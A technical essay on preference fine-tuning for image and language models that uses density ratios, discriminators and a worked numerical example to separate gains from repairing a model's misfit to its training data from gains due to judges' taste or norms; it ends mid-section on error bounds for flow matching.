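# How much of the gain from preference fine-tuning is better fit to data, and how much is values

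## What preference fine-tuning is credited with, and what else it may do

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative AI models, which write text and make images. Human or AI judges compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and developers then train the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "a technique for training AI systems to align with human goals". Work on video games popularised the standard method in 2017, and it became famous when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

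On the usual account, a model first learns to imitate its training data, and people's comparisons of its outputs then teach it what they want. Image models don't fit this account easily. Their developers use reinforcement learning on human preferences to get realistic pictures with well-formed faces and coherent objects, yet the photographs in the training data already had these properties. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) find it puzzling that a model can't learn such properties from the data but can recover them afterwards through reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that the model imitated its data imperfectly and reinforcement learning corrects the errors. The judges' labels would then have helped produce a real gain, but the model need not have learned anything about human values, because someone could have found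 the same errors by comparing its pictures with real photographs.

### The stages of training

A language model first learns to imitate text. In this stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats.

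Diffusion and flow models, the dominant kind for images, are trained on images blended with varying amounts of random noise. The network learns to predict the direction from the noisy version towards a clean image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the directions it predicts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the imitation on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a chatbot, these are good answers to questions. For the image model in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), they were pictures that the developers required to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. Preference fine-tuning usually comes next. For current language models, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a further stage of reinforcement learning that uses no preferences, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check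 the answer.

From here on, "base model" means the model that enters the training stage under discussion. For preference fine-tuning, this is usually a model that has already gone through SFT. The base model's output distribution is p, so it produces the output x with probability p(x). The data distribution, q, is the distribution of real examples that the base model was trained to reproduce. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, p would equal q.

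### How comparisons become a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two outputs for it and a label for the better one. To turn pairs into a score, developers need an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output x a number r(x), its reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers output a to output b at

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

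where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only differences in reward count. This is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example: if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real judges may do no such thing.

Developers fit r by training a neural network to give the labelled winners a high probability of winning. The result is a preference reward model, which can score outputs that no human has seen. Reinforcement learning then looks for a new model π that solves

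maximise E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖p),

where the average E runs over outputs x that π produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same outputs, of log(π(x)/p(x)). It measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the search would wander into outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

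The best possible π has an exact formula:

t(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (With a prompt, all these probabilities are conditional on it, and Z depends on it too.) To see why t is best, put both terms of the objective under one average, r(x) − β log(π(x)/p(x)), and substitute the formula for t. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖t). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals t. So t is the preferred target, the distribution at which preference fine-tuning aims.

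The formula reweights the base model's outputs. One extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, however high its reward. The formula also doesn't depend on why the reward is high. An image that scores one unit more for having the right number of fingers gets the same boost as one that scores one unit more for a golden sunset.

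Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut to the same optimum, usually abbreviated DPO. Solve the formula above for the reward and it becomes β log(t(x)/p(x)) plus a constant. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant drops out, and the model under training can take the place of the reward model. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

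−log σ(β log[π(w)/p(w)] − β log[π(l)/p(l)]).

Training lowers the DPO loss by making winners more probable relative to the base model, compared with losers. DPO uses a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The shared optimum holds only under ideal conditions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, short of this optimum, a lower DPO loss need not mean that judges prefer the model more often.

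### Misfit and repair

Misfit is a difference between the base model's outputs (p) and the data it learned from (q), and repair is a change that moves p towards q. The preference component is the part of a change that moves the model from q towards the preference target (t), and the model cannot learn this part from examples of q alone.

Photographs almost never show a hand with six fingers, so q gives such hands almost no probability. If an image model draws them fairly often, it fits the data poorly, and training that makes them rare improves the fit. A judge who marks down a six-fingered hand has a sincere preference, but the photographs already contained the information in that label.

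The equivalent in text is a reply that drifts off topic. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and finally the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers in two sentences that give Bush's name and his dates in office.

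Whether the wandering counts as misfit depends on which data one takes as q. Web pages contain strings of loosely related facts, so a model that fit the web perfectly would sometimes produce one. The same reply is clearly a misfit if q is the question-and-answer examples used in SFT. The contrast also doesn't show which stage removed the wandering, because Tülu 3 went through both SFT and preference fine-tuning.

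For images, q is easier to define, but it can reflect people's taste. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes starting with more than 10 billion raw images and keeping fewer than 45% of them. One filter was an aesthetics model based on criteria for colour, light and composition that the company's artists had drawn up. Repairing a model's fit to such a collection also gives the model some of the artists' taste.

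### Four things a higher score can reflect

At least four kinds of change could lead judges, or a reward model trained on their choices, to score a tuned model higher than its base model.

One use of preference fine-tuning is to repair defects in a model's output. The Tencent team uses DPO mainly to reduce structural distortion, unstable sampling and visible synthetic artifacts, then uses reinforcement learning to improve text-image alignment, realism and aesthetic appeal. The division is not strict, because the team also credits the DPO stage with some aesthetic improvement. Still, the team is using a method designed to learn human preferences largely to remove defects that the training photographs did not have.

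Preference fine-tuning can also select a style or format that the model could already produce. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant trained on a great deal of mediocre code and a little excellent code, which developers want to write like the excellent part. A model that matched the data perfectly would still write mostly mediocre code, so this change doesn't correct a poor fit to the data. But the model had the skill to write excellent code before preference fine-tuning. Chat models show the same effect in layout. Lambert compares two answers from the Tülu 3 family, one from the SFT model and one from the model after DPO, and finds that they contain similar information, but the second is longer and has more structure and formatting. He describes preference fine-tuning as "largely about *style*", though he also objects to people who say "just style", because presentation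 affects how well readers take in an answer.

A third possibility is aesthetic taste. Image work mostly measures this, through preferences for things like warmer light, a prettier face or a more dramatic composition. Two images can both be plausible as photographs even though most people prefer one.

Norms are the fourth, and research on language models tries to measure them through the stances a model takes, the requests it refuses and its honesty. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that fitted human writing perfectly might assert it half the time. Developers want the model to know about the misconception without asserting it, and improving the fit to the data can't achieve this, because even a perfect fit would leave the behaviour in place. People usually mean this kind of change when they speak of giving a model values.

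Fitting preference data can depend more on style than on norms. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tuned Google's Gemma 2 chat models on preference data through an adapter that could only turn interpretable internal features up or down. After training, disabling the adapter's control of style features, such as lists and punctuation, raised the 2-billion-parameter model's preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its control of features for ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model. Both models had already been instruction-tuned and may have had few norms left to learn from these pairs, so the result does not show that preference data never carry any.

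### Why a single score hides the difference

Preference labels themselves mix fit to data with values. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on tuning image models to human choices, lists "awkward combinations of limbs and facial expressions" as examples of failure to match human aesthetic preferences. But a misplaced limb is surely first a failure to match photographs. Labelling instructions also vary. Labellers for the Pick-a-Pic dataset had instructions to click the image they personally preferred, while raters for the ImageReward model had instructions to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt.

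Careful instructions only partly stop attractiveness from influencing how people rank faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Because both photographs are real, a consistent preference between them can't come from detecting misfit. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge fidelity and quality (p = 0.0018), and the tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

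In simulated tournaments built from these rankings, attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A model could therefore rise on a leaderboard while its output moves further from its data. Reward models also tend to score attractive faces higher. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference reward models, between 0.49 and 0.68. In the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

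Researchers usually summarize a comparison with a win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer the tuned model's output to a rival's. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate is the only evaluation that respects both what judges prefer and how often the model produces each output, up to a rescaling that preserves the order of preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, average reward is a rescaled win rate too. The proof makes a good case for win rates, but it also suggests their limit. An image model that learns to draw hands more accurately and one that learns to draw prettier faces can both win 60% of comparisons. To tell them apart, a researcher needs something besides the overall verdicts, such as a sample of real data.

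Claims about a model's values often rest on how highly people rate its responses. Rafailov and colleagues write that existing methods "instill the desired behaviors" in a language model using human preferences. Casper and colleagues caution that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. Even when approval is sincere and well informed, people may be approving of a repaired fault in the model's output rather than a change in its values.

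The remaining question is how much of a measured gain is better fit to data and how much could count as values. Density ratios come first, because researchers can use them to estimate the split with a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes real examples from generated ones. The image cases come next, because photographs supply a fairly clear q. They cover why training to match data misses realism, what a discriminator can achieve as the reward, and how far photographs can replace preference labels. The language cases are harder, and they start with models trained to distinguish real examples from their own outputs and methods that treat approved answers as the target. They then cover annotators' preference for text to which the model already assigns high probability, the role of style and format, and studies that track a model's stances through each stage of post-training.

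## Splitting a gain with density ratios

To tell how much of a gain comes from better-drawn hands and how much from prettier faces, a researcher needs to compare how common each kind of output is in the data, in the base model and in the preferred target. A density ratio makes this comparison by dividing an output's probability under one distribution by its probability under another. If broken images make up 2% of the data and 20% of a model's output, their ratio of data to model is 0.1, so the model produces them ten times as often as they appear in the data.

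Preference fine-tuning also involves density ratios, since its target reweights the base model's outputs. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, describe the usual preference methods as estimating the ratio between an aligned model and the model it started from. We can therefore measure misfit and preference on the same scale.

### What a discriminator estimates

Nobody can look up q(x), the probability of a particular photograph. But anyone with a sample of photographs can train a discriminator to tell them from generated images. Suppose it gets equal numbers of each, and D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training minimises the logistic loss

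−E_q[log D(x)] − E_p[log(1 − D(x))].

Each output x contributes −q(x) log D(x) − p(x) log(1 − D(x)) to this loss. A flexible enough classifier can choose D(x) separately for every x, so it's enough to minimise each contribution alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(x)/D(x) = p(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D(x) = q(x) / [q(x) + p(x)].

The logit of D is log[D/(1 − D)], which simplifies to log[q(x)/p(x)]. Training a classifier just to tell real samples from generated ones therefore gives an estimate of the log density ratio without requiring knowledge of either density.

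The equal numbers of real and generated examples matter because, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) explains, unequal classes require a correction to the odds. With nine real examples for every generated one, each logit is too high by log 9, or about 2.2. A constant offset like this is harmless in a reward, because the normalising constant Z absorbs it, but it would make an average of logits wrong by the same amount, and the split depends on such an average. The offset is easy to check for, since the average of q/p over the base model's outputs has to be 1.

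The logit can also serve as the reward in preference fine-tuning. Put r(x) = log[q(x)/p(x)] into the formula for the optimum, p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, set β to 1, the "unit weight", and the result is

p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = q(x),

with Z equal to 1, provided the base model can produce everything in the data. So KL-regularised training on the discriminator's logit aims at the data distribution, with no preference labels anywhere. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned image models this way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, prove a matching result for a method without a separate reward, which builds the discriminator out of the model's own likelihoods.

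At other values of β, the optimum is no longer q. When β is one half, it is proportional to q²/p, so outputs that the base model overproduced become rarer than they are in the data. Zheng and colleagues prove that their loss overshoots in the same way when they rescale the ratio.

### Repair and preference in one equation

For any output, t/p equals q/p times t/q. In logarithms,

log[t(x)/p(x)] = log[q(x)/p(x)] + log[t(x)/q(x)].

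Averaging over the outputs of the target gives

KL(t‖p) = E_t[log(q/p)] + KL(t‖q).

The left side is the distance that preference fine-tuning has to cover to reach its target, in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The repair term, E_t[log(q/p)], measures how much of that distance a perfect fit to the data would cover. The preference component, KL(t‖q), is the distance that remains even for a model that fits the data perfectly.

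The equation holds for any three distributions, so no experiment could refute it. It describes where the target lies relative to the data and the base model. Training can reach t without passing through q.

Rewards split in the same way. If t is the optimum for a reward r, then r(x) = β[log(q(x)/p(x)) + log(t(x)/q(x))] plus a constant. The first log term is the discriminator's logit, so a preference reward contains it even when the judges who supplied the labels never compared anything with real data.

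The preference component can't be negative, but the repair term, KL(t‖p) − KL(t‖q), is negative whenever the base model is closer to the target than the data are. Suppose judges like vivid colours and the base model's pictures are more vivid than the photographs. Fitting the data better would make the pictures duller, and preference fine-tuning would then have to restore the lost vividness.

The split also fails entirely when an output that the base model can produce never appears in the data. Because t only reweights p, it still gives that output a nonzero probability. For that output, log(q/p) is minus infinity and log(t/q) is plus infinity.

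### A worked example

Suppose that every image is either sound or broken and, independently, either plain or vivid. In the data, 98% of images are sound and 50% are vivid. The base model has the right share of vivid images, 50%, but only 80% of its images are sound. The preferred target is 98% sound and 80% vivid. The log ratios for the four kinds of image are:

| Image | log(q/p) | log(t/q) | log(t/p) |
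|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and vivid | 0.203 | 0.470 | 0.673 |
| Sound and plain | 0.203 | −0.916 | −0.713 |
| Broken and vivid | −2.303 | 0.470 | −1.833 |
| Broken and plain | −2.303 | −0.916 | −3.219 |

The discriminator's logit, log(q/p), depends only on soundness, because the base model already matches the data on vividness. Its average over the target's outputs is 0.98 × 0.203 − 0.02 × 2.303 = 0.153 nats. The preference component is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats. The total is 0.346 nats, of which repair accounts for 44%.

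Even a perfect discriminator would classify only 59% of images correctly here, because most of the base model's images have no flaws and look just like the data. A misfit that is hard to spot in individual images can still account for nearly half of the movement.

The repair term becomes negative if we change the example slightly, so that 70% of the base model's images are vivid. Matching the data still gains 0.153 nats on soundness but now loses 0.167 on vividness, so the repair term is −0.014. The preference component stays at 0.193, which is 108% of the new total of 0.179, so a percentage is not much use as a summary here.

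### The share depends on the unit

Developers report gains as scores or win rates, hardly ever in nats. Suppose each image in the original example scores 1 for being sound plus 0.5 for being vivid. The base model averages 1.05, a perfect fit to the data would average 1.23, and the target averages 1.38. Repair accounts for 0.18 of the total gain of 0.33, or 55%. If vividness scored a full point, the same repair would account for 38%, even though the three distributions would be unchanged.

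For real models, the gain is often measured by the score of a preference reward model, which can rise while people's opinion of the outputs falls. The 2026 paper *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* reports that, in a blind comparison, people ranked images optimised for two general-purpose reward models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, below the starting images. It concludes that the optimisation made the images worse. The reward gain to be split in this case does not correspond to any gain in people's choices.

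### The share depends on the order

The scores so far add soundness and vividness together, but often the value of one depends on the other. A vivid picture of a mangled dog may be no better than a dull one. Suppose instead that a broken image scores 0, a sound plain image 1 and a sound vivid image 1.5. The base model now averages 1.000 and the target 1.372, a gain of 0.372.

If repair comes first, it raises the average to 1.225 and accounts for 60% of the gain. If preference comes first, the model moves to 80% sound and 80% vivid, and the average is 1.120. Repair then adds the remaining 0.252, which is 68% of the gain. Repair adds more when it comes second because each image it repairs is then more likely to be vivid.

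The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging each contributor's added value over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. Here it gives repair the mean of 0.225 and 0.252, or 64% of the gain. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to value different sources of preference data. The shares always add up to the whole gain, but the averaging is a convention for dividing a joint product. It also leaves the choice of unit open, and Tamine and colleagues stress that a source's value depends on the measure of quality.

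SFT's share of a combined gain can change considerably depending on whether it is counted first or second. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to set up a class of optimisation problems. The model started at 9.1% accuracy and reached 34.1% with SFT alone, 18.9% with DPO alone, and 40.2% with SFT followed by DPO. SFT therefore supplies 80% of the combined gain if it is counted first and 68% if it is counted second. SFT's share is instead larger when counted second if DPO is replaced with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. GRPO alone reached 23.5% and SFT followed by GRPO reached 58.3%, so SFT's share is 51% if counted first and 71% if counted second.

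The gains from SFT and DPO overlapped, while SFT and GRPO reinforced each other. Neither pair is an example of better fit to data combined with a change in values, since every score measured accuracy. The researchers also trained each combination in only one order, so calculating SFT's gain as if it came second assumes that the reverse order would have reached the same final score.

That assumption holds in theory. Tamine and colleagues prove that, for DPO and similar losses, each source of preferences adds its own fixed amount to the log-probability of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. The final model therefore doesn't depend on the order in which the sources are used. The proof requires every stage to reach its exact optimum and to use the previous stage's model as the reference.

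Real training stops short of the optimum, and the order of the stages then affects the model itself. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that some stages train a model on its own outputs, so earlier stages change their training data. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on checkable answers made a model much stronger, but a later stage of learning from a teacher damaged it.

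### Ways to measure the split

The most direct experiment that follows from the equation is to repair a model and then tune it on preferences. Beltran-Velez and colleagues did this with image models, using the ImageReward score to train both the base model and a version they had already repaired with a discriminator.

Tuning a repaired model with the same preference reward and the same β rewards soundness twice, because the preference reward already contains the discriminator's logit. The optimum is then proportional to q × t/p instead of t. In the worked example, 80% of the images from that distribution are vivid, as intended, but only 0.17% are broken, against 2% in both the data and the target. To reach t, the second stage would need a reward for taste alone, log(t/q), which a researcher could obtain by dividing the preference reward by β and subtracting the discriminator's logit.

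A Shapley average needs results from both orders, but the reverse order is even more awkward. With an ordinary preference reward, the model reaches t in the first stage. A new discriminator would then reward whatever distinguishes the data from the tuned model, and training on its logit to "repair" the fit would remove the preference, taking vividness back down to 50%. Here too, the experiment makes sense only with a reward for taste alone.

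Nobody seems to have run repair and preference in both orders. The closest experiment is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They chose survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers, mixed the groups' answers in known proportions, and trained three language models on the mixtures. After SFT, they applied DPO and GRPO in both orders. On questions that the training covered, the models favoured the more common opinion more than the training mixture did. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly. Both stages taught opinions, so the experiment shows that order matters but doesn't separate fit from preference.

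A third approach compares tuned models at equal drift, because a model that has moved further from its starting point has had more opportunity to gain reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues plotted a preference reward against changes in brightness, saturation and three other simple image statistics. The models that started from a repaired version scored higher at comparable drift. KL divergence would have been a poor measure of drift because each run had a penalty for moving away from its own starting point, and the starting points differed. The five statistics are a reasonable substitute for detecting garish pictures, but the faces or compositions in a model's images could change a good deal without affecting them.

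Regression would take less compute than any of these methods, as it needs no further training of the image model. Since a preference reward is a multiple of the sum of log(q/p) and log(t/q), a researcher could regress the reward on the discriminator's logit over a large set of images and count the part that the logit predicts as repair. This appears to be only a proposal so far, and the answer would depend heavily on the set of images. In the worked example, the logit explains 68% of the variance in log(t/p) across the base model's images but only 20% across the data, which cont ​ains few broken images. Taste and misfit can also be correlated. If the base model made too few vivid images, the logit would be higher for vivid images, and the regression could count judges' liking for colours more vivid than the data as repair.

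No study appears to have published a percentage split between repair and preference. The results of Beltran-Velez and colleagues support the conclusion that preference fine-tuning achieves a better trade-off when the model is repaired first. They can't support a statement such as "half of the gain is repair" unless one chooses a unit for the gain and an order for repair and preference.

### What the features leave out

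Discriminators for images often work on extracted features instead of raw pixels. Beltran-Velez and colleagues passed each image through a pretrained network and trained the discriminator on the resulting features φ(x), a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. The logit then estimates the ratio between the data and the base model in φ. The optimum of training on this logit at unit weight is the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all those that match the data in φ.

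To prove this, we group all possible images by their features φ(x). The KL divergence from the base model then splits into a between-group part, which compares how often each group occurs, and a within-group part, which compares the relative probabilities of the images inside each group. Every model that matches the data in φ has the same between-group part. The within-group part is zero only for a model that keeps the base model's relative probabilities inside each group. A reward that depends only on φ(x) keeps them, since it multiplies the probability of every image in a group by the same factor.

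This kind of training cannot correct a fault that φ doesn't encode. If the features in the worked example recorded vividness but not soundness, the discriminator would find no difference between the data and the base model. The repair term would be zero, and all 0.346 nats would appear to be preference. The measured share of repair therefore depends on the features, and poor features can make a model appear to have learned more preference than it did.

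Dropping the pretrained features doesn't solve the problem. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained a discriminator from scratch. It classified 95% of validation images correctly but produced the worst reward of the four designs they compared.

### When the distributions barely overlap

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio very badly, so high accuracy is often a bad sign. Nearly every sample is easy to classify, so very different ratios give nearly the same loss. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this problem a density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats.

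Their simplest demonstration uses two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. With 10,000 samples, the classifier's estimate of the ratio was still far off. The classifier has a single adjustable parameter and can represent the true ratio exactly, so neither its design nor the optimisation explains the error. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

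Long outputs make such gaps likely. A language model that differs from its data by only 0.1 nats per token differs by 50 nats over a 500-token answer. Estimated ratios can also be inaccurate when the gap is below 20 nats. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows a classifier giving noticeably inaccurate ratios for two round Gaussians in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), with a KL divergence of just 9 nats.

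Small errors in the classifier's probability can turn into large errors in the ratio. If the true probability that an image is real is 0.99, the ratio is 99. An estimate of 0.999 is off by less than 0.01 but implies a ratio of 999. On the log scale, that is an error of 2.3 nats, more than six times the whole gain in the worked example. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that the error in a weighted average can grow without limit in this way even while the classifier's own error stays small.

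Another weakness of the split is that the discriminator learns from samples of q and p, but the repair term averages its logit over samples of t. Strong preference fine-tuning can push a model towards pictures that are rare in both the data and the base model's output, such as extremely bright ones. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) warns that a ratio estimator extrapolates outside the range of its samples, where nothing in the training constrains what it returns.

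Rhodes and colleagues propose addressing this by estimating the ratio in steps. They create intermediate datasets by blending samples from the two distributions, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting ratios together. In the bell-curve example, this recovered the right answer almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) criticises the method because each classifier is trained only on its own pair of datasets but is then applied to the two original distributions. It proposes a single multi-class classifier instead.

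*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) avoids exploding ratios by comparing one distribution with an equal mixture of both, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 2. For data against a base model, this ratio is twice D(x). It is a stable way to describe misfit, but the split needs log(q/p), and converting the ratio back to that form brings back the instability. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests an easy check, which is plotting a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each of the two samples. If the histograms don't overlap, there is little reason to trust the estimates.

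A language model that generates text token by token gives the exact probability of any output in a single pass, as Zheng and colleagues note, while a diffusion model needs many passes for an approximation. Researchers can therefore compute the ratio between a tuned language model and its base model directly, and they need a discriminator only to estimate log(q/p). An error in that estimate still distorts both parts of the split, because any amount it wrongly adds to repair is subtracted from preference.

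### Which data count as q

The split also depends on the choice of q, since curated data, like Tencent's, already reflect some taste. In the worked example, suppose the developers had trained the base model on a curated collection with 70% vivid images instead of 50%, with the base model and the target unchanged. The repair term would rise to 0.320 nats and the preference component would drop to 0.026, so repair would be 93% of the movement instead of 44%. Most of the judges' unchanged taste would then count as fit to data.

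The choice is harder for language. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mismatch between next-token prediction and what people want from a deployed model, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Web text includes spam, abuse and confident errors. If q is the pretraining text, a model that produces less abuse than the web fits q imperfectly, and improving the fit would mean producing more abuse, which would take the model further from what people want.

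Developers could instead take q to be the example answers used in SFT. Repair then has a more useful meaning, that the model writes more like its best examples. But people chose those examples partly for their norms, and some may decline a dangerous request or admit to not knowing something. If a model imitated them imperfectly and then improved under preference fine-tuning, the repair term would be large even if the model had learned to refuse or to be honest. This is because the term measures what the model could have learned from the chosen data, which can include values.

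## Why image models trained to match their data still miss realism

Extra fingers are an easily checked sign that an image model fits its data poorly. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a real photograph may show fewer than five fingers because some are hidden, but a generated hand with six or more is almost certainly an error. Beltran-Velez and colleagues argue that the training loss is a likely cause of such hands. The loss measures errors on noisy versions of real photographs, but during generation the model works from its own half-finished images. The loss also measures errors by squared distance, which has little to do with how bad they look.

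### Regression on noisy images

Flow matching, a common way to train image models, takes a training image x and a sample z of pure noise and blends them into

x_s = s·x + (1 − s)·z,

where the time s runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean image). Along this line, the blend moves with velocity x − z. The network v receives x_s and s, and training minimises the average of

‖v(x_s, s) − (x − z)‖²

over images, noise and times. This loss can't reach zero, because many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend. The best possible prediction, v*, is the average of x − z over all those pairs. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) shows that the excess loss, meaning the amount above the lowest possible value, is exactly the mean squared distance between v and v* on the blends.

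In score matching, the network instead learns the score, the gradient of log q_s, where q_s is the distribution of the blends at time s. We can compute the score from the velocity and vice versa, so the argument applies to both.

A deterministic sampler follows v in small steps, and its only randomness is the starting noise. Let p_s be the distribution of its half-finished images at time s. If v equalled v*, p_s would equal q_s at every time and the finished images would follow q exactly. In practice, training doesn't reach v*, so p_s comes to differ from q_s. The loss measures v's errors only on images from q_s, even though the sampler applies v to images from p_s.

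Let r(x) be any property of an image x scored from 0 to 1. For example, r(x) could be 1 if the image has well-formed hands and 0 otherwise. Does a small excess loss guarantee that the average of r is about the same in the model's images as in the data?

### How a small error grows

In the worst case, it guarantees nothing. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 3.1, and their simplest example replaces images with single numbers. The data follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The blends then follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation

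ρ(s) = √(s²τ² + (1 − s)²),

which goes from 1 at the start to τ at the end. The correct velocity pulls every point inwards at the rate that keeps up with this narrowing.

Suppose the network has learned the correct velocity plus a slight outward push of √ε · x/ρ(s). On the blends, x/ρ(s) has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared error is exactly ε at every time. In generation, however, the push moves points outwards, and points further out get a stronger push. Solving the equation of motion shows that the outputs are too widely spread by a factor of

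exp(√ε ∫ ds/ρ(s)),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. On the model's own path, the mean squared error at time s is ε·k(s), where k(s) is the square of the same factor with the integral stopped at s.

With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the integral is about 5.3 and the outputs spread 1.7 times as widely as the data. If r is 1 within two of the data's standard deviations from the centre and 0 elsewhere, it averages 95% in the data but 76% in the outputs. By the end, the error on the model's own path is 0.029, almost three times the error measured by the loss.

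The integral is roughly log(2/τ), so it grows without limit as the data become more concentrated, and the average of r can fall arbitrarily close to zero. But the integral grows so slowly that, with ε still at 0.01, τ has to fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the outputs are ten times too wide.

The full proposition is stronger because the data and the property can be chosen before the velocity field. If r is close to zero in some region, there is a velocity field with arbitrarily small training error that sends almost all its outputs there. The proof uses a thin band that sweeps through the space. At any moment the band covers very few of the blends, so a wrong velocity inside it hardly affects the loss. But the band carries along any path it catches, and by the end it has pushed nearly all the paths into the bad region.

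### Drift in real models

No trained network is likely to contain such a construction, which Beltran-Velez and colleagues call adversarial. Milder drift is well documented and is called exposure bias. *ReflexFlow* (2025) defines it for flow matching. In training, the network's input is a blend of a real image and noise, but in generation the input comes from the network's previous prediction and includes its errors. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares this with text generation, where a model trains on real sentences but has to continue text it generated itself.

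The same paper uses exposure bias to explain why an image model called ADM, trained with 1,000 noise levels, mostly produced its best images with only 100 to 300 sampling steps. More steps should follow the learned velocity more accurately, but errors can also accumulate over those extra steps.

Some of this drift is easy to reduce. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023) scales down the network's output slightly during sampling, which brings its inputs closer to those it was trained on. This improved several kinds of diffusion model without retraining. *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) instead simulates generation during training and uses the resulting drift to correct the network. Both methods are repair in the sense used here, and neither needs preference labels.

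Robotics researchers encountered this problem earlier, in imitation learning. A car trained to steer from recordings of a good driver has examples only from the middle of the lane. Once a small mistake takes it towards the verge, it has no examples to follow, and its next mistake is likely to be larger. In DAgger, a well-known remedy, the learner drives and an expert shows what to do in the situations it gets into. Beltran-Velez and colleagues draw this parallel explicitly, where q_s corresponds to the expert's situations and p_s to the learner's.

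### When a small loss is enough

A smooth velocity field rules out the snowplough. Inside the band the velocity is wrong, and just outside it the velocity is right, so a thinner band needs a steeper change. Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023), in *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, prove a guarantee for fields that change at a limited rate. If the learned velocity at time s changes by at most L_s per unit of distance, then

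W₂(p, q) ≤ (root-mean-square velocity error) × exp(∫ L_s ds).

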